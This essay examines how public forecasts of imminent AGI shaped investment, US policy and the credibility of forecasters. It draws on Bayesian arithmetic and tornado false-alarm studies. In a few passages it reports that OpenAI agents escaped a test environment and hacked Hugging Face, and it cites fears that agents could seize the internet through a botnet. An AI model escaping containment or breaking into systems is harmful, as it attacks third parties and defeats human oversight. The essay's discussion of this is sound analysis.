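In "Situational Awareness", a 165-page essay from June 2024, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner gave readers reasons both to fear superintelligence and to want America to build it first. He predicted that AI would be able to do any remote job by about 2027 and that vastly superhuman AI would follow about a year later, according to *Summary of Situational Awareness*. His chapter summaries, which the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2024) reproduces, warn that failure "could easily be catastrophic". In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, he argued that superintelligence would give a decisive economic and military advantage, and that the free world's survival would be at stake in the race with China.

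Aschenbrenner then founded an investment firm focused on AGI. *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy* (Goldman, 2025) reports that by October 2025 it was a $1.5 billion hedge fund and he had influence from Silicon Valley to Washington. The fund bet on power companies and Bitcoin miners, whose sites already have large electricity supplies. It grew to more than $20 billion within two years of its launch, according to Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness soars past $20bn*, which cites unnamed sources in the Wall Street Journal. The fund also took serious risks, and it "nearly blew up" in July 2026, according to *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel* (Roytburg, 2026).

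The fund probably did less to speed up AI than its size suggests. The same sources reported gains of more than 1,000%, enough to turn less than $2 billion into $20 billion without new money from investors. A fund that buys existing shares also pays the previous owner, and the company benefits only indirectly, because a higher share price makes it cheaper to raise money later. Messinger, in *ChanaMessinger's Shortform*, was nervous about the fund from the start but expected Aschenbrenner's ideas to matter mostly through their influence on policymakers and governments.

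### Can anyone believe it and not be afraid?

In the online discussion of a 2025 post by Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, one person worried that investors who accept short timelines but not the danger might rush to put "briefcases full of cash" into the race. A researcher who had shared this worry before publishing a paper replied that it had not come true, and that very few people sincerely believe in short timelines without being scared.

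In the researcher's experience, people who seem unafraid usually predict that AI companies' revenue will grow a hundredfold in five years, not that those companies could soon impose a worldwide dictatorship. Venture capitalists who think this way mostly want to fund start-ups that build products on existing models, because few can afford to invest in the biggest developers. The researcher noticed no jump in Nvidia's share price after the paper came out, but admitted that the people who got in touch were probably not typical.

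This may be right about sincere belief, but people can speed up AI without believing that superintelligence is near. An investor who expects only a hundredfold rise in revenue already has enough reason to pay for more data centres. Fear doesn't always make people cautious, either. Aschenbrenner was frightened, partly because China might build superintelligence first.

### Marcus's "own goal"

In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Gary Marcus argues that the people who shouted loudest about imminent AGI wanted to slow AI down but accelerated it. He says they gave AI companies free publicity and helped convince the White House that language models were critical to the nation's survival. His main example is a clash between Anthropic and Pete Hegseth, who runs the US defence department. In Marcus's account, Anthropic's Dario Amodei would not let the military use his company's AI for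 mass surveillance or for autonomous drones without human control. Hegseth dismissed him, and OpenAI signed a contract with weaker limits.

Marcus quotes the writer Casey Mock, who thinks the people giving these warnings expected politicians to respond sensibly to careful arguments. In his view, they did not consider what impulsive or ideological officials would do on hearing that AI was the most important technology in history. This is a good criticism of anyone who plans a warning on the assumption that its audience will be reasonable.

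The evidence that the warnings caused the clash is thin, and Marcus himself claims only that they did so "perhaps in part". A defence department would want better surveillance and drones whether AGI was due in 2028 or 2058. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that in December 2025 the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. By May 2026 officials had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, although none had shipped by then. Officials who believed Aschenbrenner's argument and saw AI as a matter of national survival would hardly have approved these sales. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach similarly finds that Aschenbrenner's forecasts about computing and energy held up better than those about how governments would respond.

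Marcus's case also depends on the forecasts being badly wrong. In the summer of 2025, he struggled to find any field in which language models acted without human intervention. A year later, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If the warnings were roughly accurate, governments would have noticed AI's power anyway, and the warnings at most made them notice sooner. That might still have done harm, but less than Marcus suggests.

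### Engineers who join because they are worried

The warning can also draw people who take the danger seriously into AI companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that he entered the field in 2014 because he thought AI would be the best way to speed up medical research. Within two years he was working on its risks and wondering whether he should be in the field at all. He decided that the size of the risk depends on who builds AI and how, and later co-founded Anthropic to set a good example.

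Amodei says many of Anthropic's recruits chose it because of a responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the same practice. He calls this a "race to the top". He admits that it works best for the company in the lead and that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's example encourages its competitors to race to superintelligence too, while the safety standards it sets are still far too low.

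Nobody knows how much faster AI has moved because worried people joined AI companies. If most of Anthropic's staff would otherwise have worked for another AI company, its reputation for caution mainly changed where they worked, but if many would have stayed out of the industry, the warning added skilled people to the race.

### The calls to slow down

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures that day, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and soon passed 1,200. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed it. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

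The signatories face the same problem as the official in the example. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that they increasingly agree a slowdown may be necessary, but that no company can risk slowing down alone. An early count in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* found that 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and its AI company DeepMind. These percentages are rough because the staff totals came from LinkedIn.

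Nate Soares complained that the letter still softened the danger. Its phrase "emerging risks", for example, could mean this summer's hacking or the end of humanity. Mowshowitz thinks the vagueness was deliberate and wise, because people could sign without agreeing on how bad things might get. Even someone worried mostly about China could support better ways to check whether China is keeping an agreement.

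Amodei went further on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, where he wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly and committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company. He also wanted companies in democratic countries to coordinate, and governments to seek agreement with authoritarian states. According to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*, Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to let in outside evaluators too, and Elon Musk of xAI replied that "Dario is right".

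### What changed between 2025 and 2026

Short timelines can't explain why these calls came when they did, because many insiders already had short timelines in 2025. *AI 2027* had already appeared, and Anthropic was predicting powerful AI by early 2027. Outsiders had also asked for stronger measures. CAIS's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* reports that more than 50,000 people signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. The big change in 2026 was that so many people inside the companies joined the calls.

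Amodei gives two reasons for changing his mind. AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and the Hugging Face attack had shown how badly AI agents could behave. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because researchers couldn't learn much about controlling dangerous models from the weak ones they had then, which he compares to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

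The Hugging Face attack probably brought in signatures for the employees' letter rather than inspiring it. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) links the letter to the alarm after the attack. But the letter doesn't mention Hugging Face, and Anthropic had argued in June that the world lacked the tools to slow AI down.

Short timelines affected how people interpreted the attack. Amodei concedes nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but he was alarmed because he thought that within 6 to 12 months, a similar group of agents might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Someone who expects slow progress could treat the same break-in as an ordinary security failure. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, who signed the letter, also gave a timeline as his reason for urgency, saying that many experts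 consider an intelligence explosion plausible within two years.

### Trump hears the opportunity

Donald Trump rejected a slowdown the day after Amodei's essay came out. He conceded that some regulation might be necessary, but blamed "negative forces" for "bringing up things that won't happen", according to *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026). "Whoever wins AI wins," he said. His allies called the warnings overblown or self-serving, Garekar reports in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (2026).

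Trump closely resembles the listener Marcus fears, who accepts the opportunity and dismisses the danger. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* reports that on 19 November he told Asia-Pacific leaders that AI was "almost completely good" and that he would not let anyone stifle it. He also called it "superintelligence", but he uses that name for AI in general, so the word doesn't show that he expects superhuman machines soon. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) says he sees the industry as critical to global competition and the American stock market. He could believe all this and still think AGI was decades away, so there is little reason to think short timelines made him want to race.

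He has not completely ignored the danger. In September he signed a voluntary safety accord with the heads of the largest AI companies, and his administration agreed with China to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

Some people calling for a slowdown also want America to stay ahead. Amodei's September plan included restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, and in November he rejected a full pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". According to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, China's state-run Global Times read the plan as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. That suspicion will make it harder to reach an agreement that would reduce the disadvantage of slowing down.

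Investors did not pull back either. Outlook India notes that Anthropic was still preparing its share sale and that xAI had raised $20 billion to speed up its AI work. Investors may have been responding to the warnings, but AI companies' products and revenue would explain their interest equally well.

### Congress after the election

In late September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced bills to ban superintelligence. Their proposal would also pause work on advanced AI until a new government department had hired its staff and written safety rules, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. People who recklessly broke some of its provisions could face up to 20 years in prison. Both bills were still in committee when Democrats won the House and Senate on 3 November. The next day, Representative Yassamin Ansari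 called for a pause and a ban on "day 1" of the new Congress.

Later that month, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that "superintelligence is arriving" and that the next year would have great consequences. Ansari replied that action "can't wait until 2027", and Sanders repeated his call for a ban, as Common Dreams reports. This is the clearest case in 2026 of politicians responding to a short timeline by demanding caution. But both had made the same demand before Wang's post, so his forecast only gave them another argument for it. Wang was apparently reacting to an unverified claim about a new capability, that Anthropic's Claude had helped prove the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics. Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, pointed out that Wang never said Meta would slow down.

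The election is weak evidence that voters want a pause. More than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice, according to Lau and colleagues, but that figure includes people who mainly object to data centres raising their electricity bills.

Trump could veto any law that slows AI down. Overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, so they would need up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. AP reports that some Republicans have joined proposals to slow AI down, but that lawmakers haven't agreed on what a final law should include.

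Representative Lori Trahan's reworked FRONTIER Act would expand the reporting of safety incidents, an obvious response to the summer's hacking. It would also require companies to disclose how they use AI to build better AI and to accept audits of that work. People with short timelines probably had more influence on this second requirement, because the runaway progress it guards against is still mostly a forecast. Trahan's Republican co-author had not yet agreed to the changes.

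## What happens to credibility when a forecast date passes?

Anthropic predicted powerful AI by early 2027, and the AI Futures Project now expects a Superhuman AI Researcher before that year ends. If those dates pass without such systems, a careful listener should lose a little trust in someone who put the chance at 20% and most of their trust in someone who was nearly certain. Many listeners won't make this distinction because they will remember only the year.

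### How much trust a failed forecast should cost

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, determines how much credibility a speaker loses. Suppose a listener thinks a speaker is equally likely to be calibrated or an alarmist. When a calibrated speaker gives events a 20% chance, about 20% of them happen. The events an alarmist warns about happen only 1% of the time, whatever probability the alarmist gives them.

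Suppose a listener thinks a speaker is equally likely to be calibrated or an alarmist. The speaker gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, and it doesn't arrive. The chance of that was 80% if the speaker is calibrated and 99% if the speaker is an alarmist. The listener's trust, meaning the probability that the speaker is calibrated, therefore falls from 50% to 0.80/(0.80 + 0.99), or about 45%. If the speaker had said 90%, trust would have fallen to 0.10/(0.10 + 0.99), or about 9%.

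| Chance the speaker gave | Trust if nothing happens | Trust if the event happens |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 45% | 95% |
| 50% | 34% | 98% |
| 90% | 9% | 99% |

Someone who says 20% therefore could lose 5 points of trust or gain 45. But if the speaker makes a new 20% forecast at the start of every year, trust falls to 26% after five uneventful years and 11% after ten, which is nearly as low as after one failed 90% forecast.

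The listener in the example can easily spot the alarmist, who is almost always wrong. A more realistic worry is a speaker who says 20% when the right figure is 10%. One uneventful year lowers the listener's trust in that speaker only from 50% to 47%. It would take many forecasts to expose such a bias, and nobody gets many chances to forecast the arrival of AGI.

### Why people remember 20% as a certainty

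If 2027 ends without AGI, a listener who heard a forecast of a 20% chance of AGI by then but remembers it as 90% will cut their trust in the forecaster to 9% when it should be 45%. This mistake is easy to make. "AGI by 2027" will be false, while "a 20% chance of AGI by 2027" will be neither true nor false, so people checking whether the forecaster was right will probably check the simpler version. A year also fits into a headline more easily than a spread of probabilities.

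Confident forecasts may also get more attention. Rode and Fischbeck (2021), in *Apocalypse now?*, reviewed forecasts of climate catastrophe and found that those that mentioned uncertainty had a smaller presence online. According to a summary from their university, *The risks of communicating extreme climate forecasts* (2021), about 43% of the 79 predictions they collected, which went back to the first Earth Day in 1970, made no mention of uncertainty. Scientists mentioned it in 81% of their forecasts and non-scientists in less than half of theirs, so someone searching the web is more likely to find a confident forecast by a non-scientist than a cautious one by a scientist.

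Rode and Fischbeck measured visibility by counting search results, so fame may account for part of the pattern. One of their confident forecasters was Prince Charles, and anything he said about the climate would have attracted attention. Still, the pattern fits what happened to *AI 2027*, whose title reached many more people than the footnote with its authors' later dates.

Rode and Fischbeck examined 79 predictions of climate catastrophe, and by the end of 2020 the deadlines of 48 had passed without the predicted catastrophe. Over half a century, the average time to the predicted catastrophe barely changed, from 22 years for the 11 predictions made before 2000 to 21 years for the 68 made later. Rode and Fischbeck compare this to the boy who cried wolf. They argue that repeated failures can make people doubt the solid climate science behind the forecasts, but they didn't measure anyone's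 trust.

AI timelines have not followed quite the same pattern. The period that counts as "short" has shrunk from ten or twenty years to about five. This would be expected if AGI is getting closer, but a group whose members keep frightening each other could also bring its dates forward, so the change is only weak evidence for the first explanation.

Rode also points out that people can only ever observe extinction forecasts failing. Forecasts of AI milestones don't have this problem, because people can see whether AI has taken over coding at the leading companies. A forecaster who was right about that would have earned some trust before any disaster.

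### What false alarms do to tornado warnings

The false-alarm effect, or crying wolf, is the loss of trust in a warner after the predicted event doesn't happen. Researchers have studied it mostly in weather warnings, which are frequent enough to analyze statistically. About three quarters of US tornado warnings are false alarms, meaning no tornado touches down in the warned area while the warning is in force.

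In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), the economists Simmons and Sutter compared tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 in areas with different false-alarm ratios, the share of warnings that turn out to be false. They estimated that a similar tornado would kill 12–29% more people and injure 14–32% more where the ratio was one standard deviation higher. This is the most worrying result, though the study doesn't show how people responded to the warnings.

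For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) telephoned 804 people between 2008 and 2010, within about a month of 17 episodes of severe weather, and asked what they had done. People in counties with more false alarms were less likely to have protected themselves. When the false-alarm ratio was ten percentage points higher, the estimated odds of taking any protective action were about 18% lower, and the odds of taking shelter were about 39% lower.

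The people Trainor and colleagues interviewed hardly seemed to notice the false alarms. More than half of the warnings in most areas were false, yet 65% of respondents rated the frequency of false alarms in their area as one or two on a scale from one to ten. These ratings didn't predict whether people took action, either. It's hard to see how false alarms could make people complacent without their noticing, so the counties may have differed in some other way. All the respondents in a county shared the same false-alarm ratio, so the finding rests on a comparison of only 17 counties. The response rate was 11%, and the researchers themselves advise significant caution.

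A larger study, *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), found no such effect. It matched four online surveys of 4,162 adults in the southeastern United States to each county's warning record over the previous five years. The false-alarm ratio did not predict whether people protected themselves, and the researchers concluded that fears of a complacent public "may be overblown". On average, 87% of the warnings in the participants' counties had been false, and about three in ten participants lived where every warning had been false. People therefore seem able to tolerate many false alarms about a danger they know is real.

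Experiments can rule out differences between counties. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015), participants decided night after night whether to salt a town's roads, using a temperature forecast and advice from a computerised aid. The experimenters controlled how often the advice was a false alarm. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*, the 354 participants showed a significant but moderate cry-wolf effect. False alarms therefore probably do some damage, though much less than in the fable.

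Warnings about AI may lose credibility more easily than tornado warnings. A tornado warning comes from an official forecaster, and people can follow it by spending a few minutes in a basement. They have also all seen pictures of tornadoes. Warnings about superintelligence often come from people whose motives the listener doubts, and following them may require a whole country to give up money or power to prevent something that has never happened. However, Alabama residents may hear dozens of false tornado warnings, while even an attentive newspaper reader will see only a few predicted AGI dates pass.

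The tornado research's findings about blame probably carry over best to AI forecasts. When Trainor and colleagues asked people what a false alarm was, 41% described a reasonable warning about something that then didn't happen. Another 35% described a warning that nobody should have given, and some of them said that forecasters had lied. People who trusted their local weather forecasters also thought false alarms were rarer. AI forecasters can expect the same division. People who already trust them will think the forecast was reasonable even though it didn't come true, while people who suspect them of selling something will think they lied.

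### Early warnings in 2022 and 2023

In April 2022, after a week of impressive results that included Google's language model PaLM, an anonymous forum member called on the leaders of effective altruism to pull the "fire alarm" for short timelines. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use money and careers to do the most good. The member estimated a more than 30% chance that extremely dangerous AI was three to seven years away. They withdrew the post within two days, apologised, and called it rash.

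The author's standing suffered long before any date had passed. One critic strongly disagreed that there was even a 10% chance of AGI within ten years. Someone else predicted that a new survey of AI researchers would show much earlier dates than the last one, but when it came out a few months later, the median had moved only from 2061 to 2059, which made the alarm look even more foolish. As of late 2026, it looks less foolish. The seven-year forecast runs until 2029, and several of the field's most cautious people now say something similar.

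In mid-2023, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies existential risk at Cambridge, worried that warnings about AI had succeeded too soon. Famous scientists and chief executives had just signed public statements about the risk of extinction, and politicians were staking their reputations on the issue. But he thought extremely dangerous AI was probably more than ten years away. If so, he wrote, the alarm of 2023 might look as silly by 2028 as *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 report on the dangers of economic and population growth that many people remember as a failed prophecy. Leaders would then be harder to persuade just as the real danger began.

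Several people thought Ó hÉigeartaigh was underestimating how strange the intervening years would be. They argued that even if transformative AI was twenty or thirty years off, AI would keep doing impressive things, and few people would look back on the warnings as a false alarm. He agreed that this was plausible or even likely. Others expected useful, apparently harmless AI to convince the public that the worriers had nearly held back something wonderful.

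So far the evidence supports the first group's view. Polls in autumn 2026 found widespread fear of AI, and AI agents had broken into Hugging Face that summer. But Ó hÉigeartaigh worried about a quiet period before the danger, which could still happen if progress stalls next year.

People can also get a reputation for crying wolf without making a failed prediction. In late 2024, the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose said that AI safety advocates had this reputation because companies kept releasing systems that didn't end the world. An AI safety writer then asked on Twitter for specific predictions of AI catastrophe that had already failed, and judged that no reply contained one. The post reached fewer than 10,000 people, many of them sympathetic, so the search wasn't very thorough. But critics often accuse Geoffrey Hinton of false alarms, and he said in 2023 that AI smarter than humans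 might take five to twenty years, a forecast nobody can call wrong before 2043.

### The backlash after GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and many people who had expected a huge leap were disappointed. Within days, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said the "doomer narratives" had been wrong. MIT Technology Review later ran a group of stories on "hype correction", including one on people who fear AI. *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, by the same writer in Obsolete, called it "a weird time to be an AI doomer". The people he interviewed, including Hinton, Helen Toner and Daniel Kokotajlo, were still worried.

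No well-known short forecast had expired when GPT-5 came out in August 2025. *AI 2027* describes the AI agents of mid-2025 as unreliable and doesn't show AI taking over research until 2027, so a disappointing model was compatible with it. GPT-5 was still evidence, and someone who had expected a bigger jump should have moved their dates later, as some forecasters did. But a single product is a poor test of a forecast that covers many years, and it couldn't show whether superintelligence would be dangerous.

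People who declared the forecasts dead were also predicting that nothing would revive them. Within about a year, more than a thousand employees of AI companies were asking for a way to slow down. Those who thought GPT-5 had settled the question made the same mistake as an alarmist who treats every new model as a sign of imminent catastrophe. They seem to have lost less credibility for it, perhaps because "progress will be ordinary" doesn't specify a year.

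### *AI 2027* and its moving dates

The AI Futures Project has changed its forecast dates more publicly than any other group. The rows below cover different milestones, so only the direction of each change is easy to compare.

| When | What the forecasters said | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | The scenario has superhuman AI in 2027, and a footnote gives somewhat later medians | First publication |
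| June 2025 | Kokotajlo gives a 50% chance by the end of 2028 | About a year later than he thought in mid-2024 |
| End of 2025 | A new model puts full coding automation three to five years later than the old one did | Later |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder is mid-2028 | Earlier |
| November 2026 | The group expects a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows progress | Earlier |

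One member of the group behind *AI 2027* has said that 2027 was roughly the most likely single year for AGI to arrive. The title isn't necessarily dishonest even if the group expected a later date, because the most likely year can come before the median. Suppose a forecaster in 2025 gives AGI an 8% chance of arriving in 2026, 18% in 2027, 14% in 2028 and 11% in 2029, with the rest spread over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the median falls in 2029, and the chance that AGI arrives by the end of 2027 is only 26%. Readers who take the title as a confident prediction will expect something the forecaster thinks is unlikely.

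The press played up the delay. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026) appeared on 7 January under the words "Leading AI Doomsayer Rethinks the Timeline for Humanity’s End". It said that Kokotajlo and his colleagues were "backpedaling", and gave their new dates as the early 2030s for autonomous AI research and about 2034 for superintelligence. The article wrongly said that the group had thought full coding automation was likely by 2027, but it also reported Kokotajlo's reply that 2027 had never been the certainty many people assumed.

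eWeek was kinder about his record than its headline suggests. It credited him with a 2021 blog post that foresaw the spread of chatbots and the value of letting models compute for longer before they answer. That earlier success gives readers a reason not to write him off over one date. Rode recommends much the same to climate scientists, saying that people who want others to believe big predictions should first show that they can make small ones.

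Three months after the article, the group moved its dates earlier again. Anyone who had read only about the backpedaling would still have thought the forecasters were backing away from their forecasts. Coverage of the November evidence was more careful, and Mother Jones reported sceptics' doubts alongside the alarming forecasts.

A good forecaster may move a date. Anyone who expects next year's date to be later should already have moved it, so good forecasts should move in both directions, as the group's have. If the group's dates had slipped by a year every year, like the climate forecasts whose dates stayed two decades away, the case that it is biased would be much stronger. But a sceptic can fairly reply that dates which move several years later and then earlier again within twelve months are too unstable to plan around.

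Eliezer Yudkowsky disliked the title "AI 2027" from the start because he expected the authors to lose their credibility in 2027. Kokotajlo replied that the group would probably have changed it if Yudkowsky had objected in time, and that he himself had argued for "What Superintelligence Looks Like". Another participant thought the title hardly mattered. In that participant's view, few people will hold the year against the authors if AI looks anything but normal by the end of 2027, and if it still looks normal, calling the scenario "AI 2029" wouldn't have protected their credibility.

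This seems right about the general public, but the November forecast has given the group more credibility to lose among people who follow the subject closely. The group gives a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist by the end of 2027. For the listener in the first example, a failed 50% forecast would lower trust to 34%. The forecasters could still defend their credibility after that loss, but they would find it much harder to recover from a failed 90% forecast.

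### A proposal to reconsider in 2028

In June 2025, Valentine, a long-standing member of the LessWrong forum, asked people who fear AI to choose a time to check whether they were mistaken. *Consider chilling out in 2028* proposes that they pause and seriously reconsider their focus on doom if the situation in January 2028 feels basically the same as it did in mid-2025. Valentine compared this to a stop-loss order, an instruction to sell a share automatically if its price falls too far. Investors place them in advance because they know they will be tempted to make excuses later.

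Valentine's parents had heard predictions that the air would become unbreathable by the 1970s and that population collapse would destroy civilisation before 2000. When they heard about the Y2K bug and the end of the Mayan calendar in 2012, they thought, "This again." Valentine suspected that talk of AI doom works partly like a Shepard tone, an audio illusion that seems to rise for ever without getting any higher, because each year feels more dire than the last but AGI is still about to arrive.

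Valentine suggested that some people project an old private distress onto the world and then find real problems to attach it to. This is speculative, and Valentine admitted it would be hard to disprove. One commenter replied that even if forecasters had distorted their dates, that wouldn't show that distress was the cause. But even if this explanation is wrong, a group that has warned of the same danger for about twenty years, by Valentine's count, should be able to say what would change its mind.

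The main objection in the replies was to the year. One person said that most people they knew with reasonably short timelines thought 2032 to 2037 was the most likely period, so about 80% of the forecasts on record would lose no credibility if 2028 passed uneventfully. Valentine, who had heard almost nothing except worries about the next few years, hadn't known this. The person who replied expected many others to get the same impression as Valentine, and thought this would cause conflict later, when people accused the whole field of confidently predicting something that only a few of its members had predicted.

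Others proposed later dates, tied to when AI companies can no longer keep sharply increasing their yearly spending on computing power. One participant expected this growth to slow substantially by about 2030 if AI hadn't transformed the economy by then, and suggested 2032 or 2034 as a better time to take stock. Another thought there might be signs as early as 2027 or 2028 if companies decided not to build the next generation of enormous data centres. These tests are more useful than a feeling that little has changed, because people can agree on them beforehand.

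One person suggested that anyone who believes the world will end in 2027 should commit to relaxing in 2028. This rule usefully holds people only to their own forecasts. It would treat Anna, who in the first section gave AGI a 20% chance by the end of 2027, differently from someone who was certain AGI would arrive by then.

The events of 2026 have made Valentine's condition hard to apply. METR has reported that the pace of progress at Anthropic has doubled, and OpenAI's agents have attacked another company, so January 2028 is unlikely to feel like mid-2025. But Valentine had expected things to look ever more dire and wanted people to ask whether they really were. By that standard, someone could still call for a rethink in 2028 if the news is alarming but nothing terrible has happened, and people on both sides would probably feel vindicated.

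A prediction may also fail because people acted on the warning. Programmers spent years fixing the Y2K bug, little went wrong on 1 January 2000, and many people concluded that the danger had been imaginary. Valentine saw that *AI 2027* could cause the same argument. The group's November forecast makes that argument even more likely, since it applies only if nobody deliberately slows progress. If AI companies slow down and 2027 passes uneventfully, the forecasters can say that the warnings worked, and their critics can say that nothing was going to happen anyway. They could settle this only by looking at how fast AI was improving just before the slowdown.

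Even if a forecast clearly failed, listeners would learn more about timing than about danger. As another reply put it, preventing harmful technology won't matter less in 2028 or any other year. AGI that would have been dangerous in 2027 could still be dangerous if it arrived in 2035.

### When cautious forecasts turn out too slow

People who expect AGI to take decades can lose credibility too. They will probably gain a little each year that AGI doesn't arrive, but they could lose nearly all of their credibility within a week if it does. Suppose one speaker gives AGI a 30% chance by the end of 2027 and another gives it 2%, and a listener thinks each is equally likely to be the better forecaster. If AGI doesn't arrive by then, the listener's confidence in the second speaker rises from 50% to 58%. If it does, that confidence falls to 6%.

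People who forecast 2050 have already faced a milder version of this. Ajeya Cotra's estimate of about 2050 was influential in the early 2020s, when many people thought it daringly early. One critic of Yudkowsky complains that Yudkowsky now calls people who believed it fools. The critic thinks this is unfair while AGI still hasn't arrived, and sees a nearly 50% chance that AI capable of destroying humanity will come after 2037. If it does, Cotra's estimate will look better than those of people who implied 2028 or 2030. Her reputation seems to have survived, since other forecasters took her warnings of November 2026 seriously.

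Most people whose forecasts turn out to be too late will never be criticized, because many others made the same mistake. Nobody remembers which researchers answered 2059 in the 2022 survey. But someone who is alone in predicting an early date will get all of the blame if the prediction fails. People who care about their reputation therefore have a reason to lean towards later dates, at least outside the circles where early ones are fashionable.

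Weather forecasters are judged more harshly when they miss a storm. Lim and colleagues cite research in which both missed tornadoes and false alarms reduced trust in the National Weather Service. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reports that after the deadly tornadoes of 2011, the Alabama forecaster James Spann said he had no doubt that false alarms had killed people. Almost 80% of the warnings in Birmingham had been false, only slightly more than the national average.

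American forecasters have since cut their false alarms, but they now detect a smaller share of tornadoes and give people less time to take shelter. Simmons and Sutter had estimated that false alarms and shorter notice do about equal harm, so they doubted that the weather service could save lives by reducing one if that increased the other. An AI researcher who stays quiet until the evidence is overwhelming makes the same tradeoff. The researcher will have no failed forecast to explain, but if AGI arrives early, the people who relied on that researcher will have had less time to prepare.

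## Should someone who warns the public name a date?

Someone who warns about superhuman AI can name a year, give the probability that it arrives by some year, leave the timing out, or describe events that would show it was close. A bare year is easy to remember, but it hides how unsure the speaker is. A probability is usually better for listeners who must decide something before a deadline, such as legislators at the start of a term, but many other listeners don't need a date.

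### Hinton's year

Geoffrey Hinton gave the best-known deadline of 2026. The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* reported that he, the physicist Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra would speak to senators for an hour on 16 September. John Kennedy of Louisiana was the only Republican senator who took part, according to HuffPost Greece's *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (2026), and nobody kept a record because the briefing was not a formal hearing.

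Someone asked Hinton how much time lawmakers had left, and he answered that it was "maybe a year" and not much longer. According to NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI' Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act* (2026), which relays an NBC News report, he said this in the briefing, but HuffPost Greece reports that he said it to reporters afterwards.

Hinton gave a longer period for superintelligence itself. He said people used to predict it in 30 or 50 years, then in 10 or 20, and that many researchers now say "only a few years". The two periods are compatible because a law has to take effect before the danger arrives. If superintelligence were three years away and Congress needed two years to pass a law and make companies comply, lawmakers would have one year left to start.

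Some press reports lost this distinction. In the Turkish newspaper Cumhuriyet, *Nobel ödüllü bilim insanı Geoffrey Hinton yapay zeka konusunda uyarıda bulundu* put "maybe a year" straight after the sentence about superintelligence, which makes Hinton seem to predict superintelligence within about a year. In India, the English summary of Mathrubhumi's *AI-യെ നിയന്ത്രണ വിധേയമാക്കണോ* (2026) said AI "could bypass human control within a year". Readers of either article may conclude in September 2027 that Hinton was wrong, even if everything he said in Washington was right.

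A deadline of "a year" also gets later when people repeat it. In November, Common Dreams wrote that Congress had "maybe a year" left, although about two months of Hinton's year had already passed. He could have prevented this by saying "by September 2027". But even a fixed date would be hard to check, because nothing visible happens when the time to act runs out. If Congress has done nothing by then, Hinton's supporters can say it is too late and sceptics that it was never urgent.

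Hinton has given other dates too. In June, Fortune (2026) reported that he saw a 10% to 20% chance of AI causing human extinction within 30 years. That doesn't contradict his advice to Congress, but someone who half remembers both will think he said 30 years in June and one year in September.

A short deadline gives lawmakers a reason to pass whatever bill is ready. A few hours after the briefing, the Senate received a request to pass the AI Emergency Button Act by unanimous consent. The bill would require developers of advanced models to build in a way to switch them off. A single objection blocks such a request, and Senator Rand Paul objected, saying Congress could kill innovation if it acted hastily before it understood the technology. Hinton's deadline made this objection easier to make, because anyone who says only a year is left is asking lawmakers to hurry.

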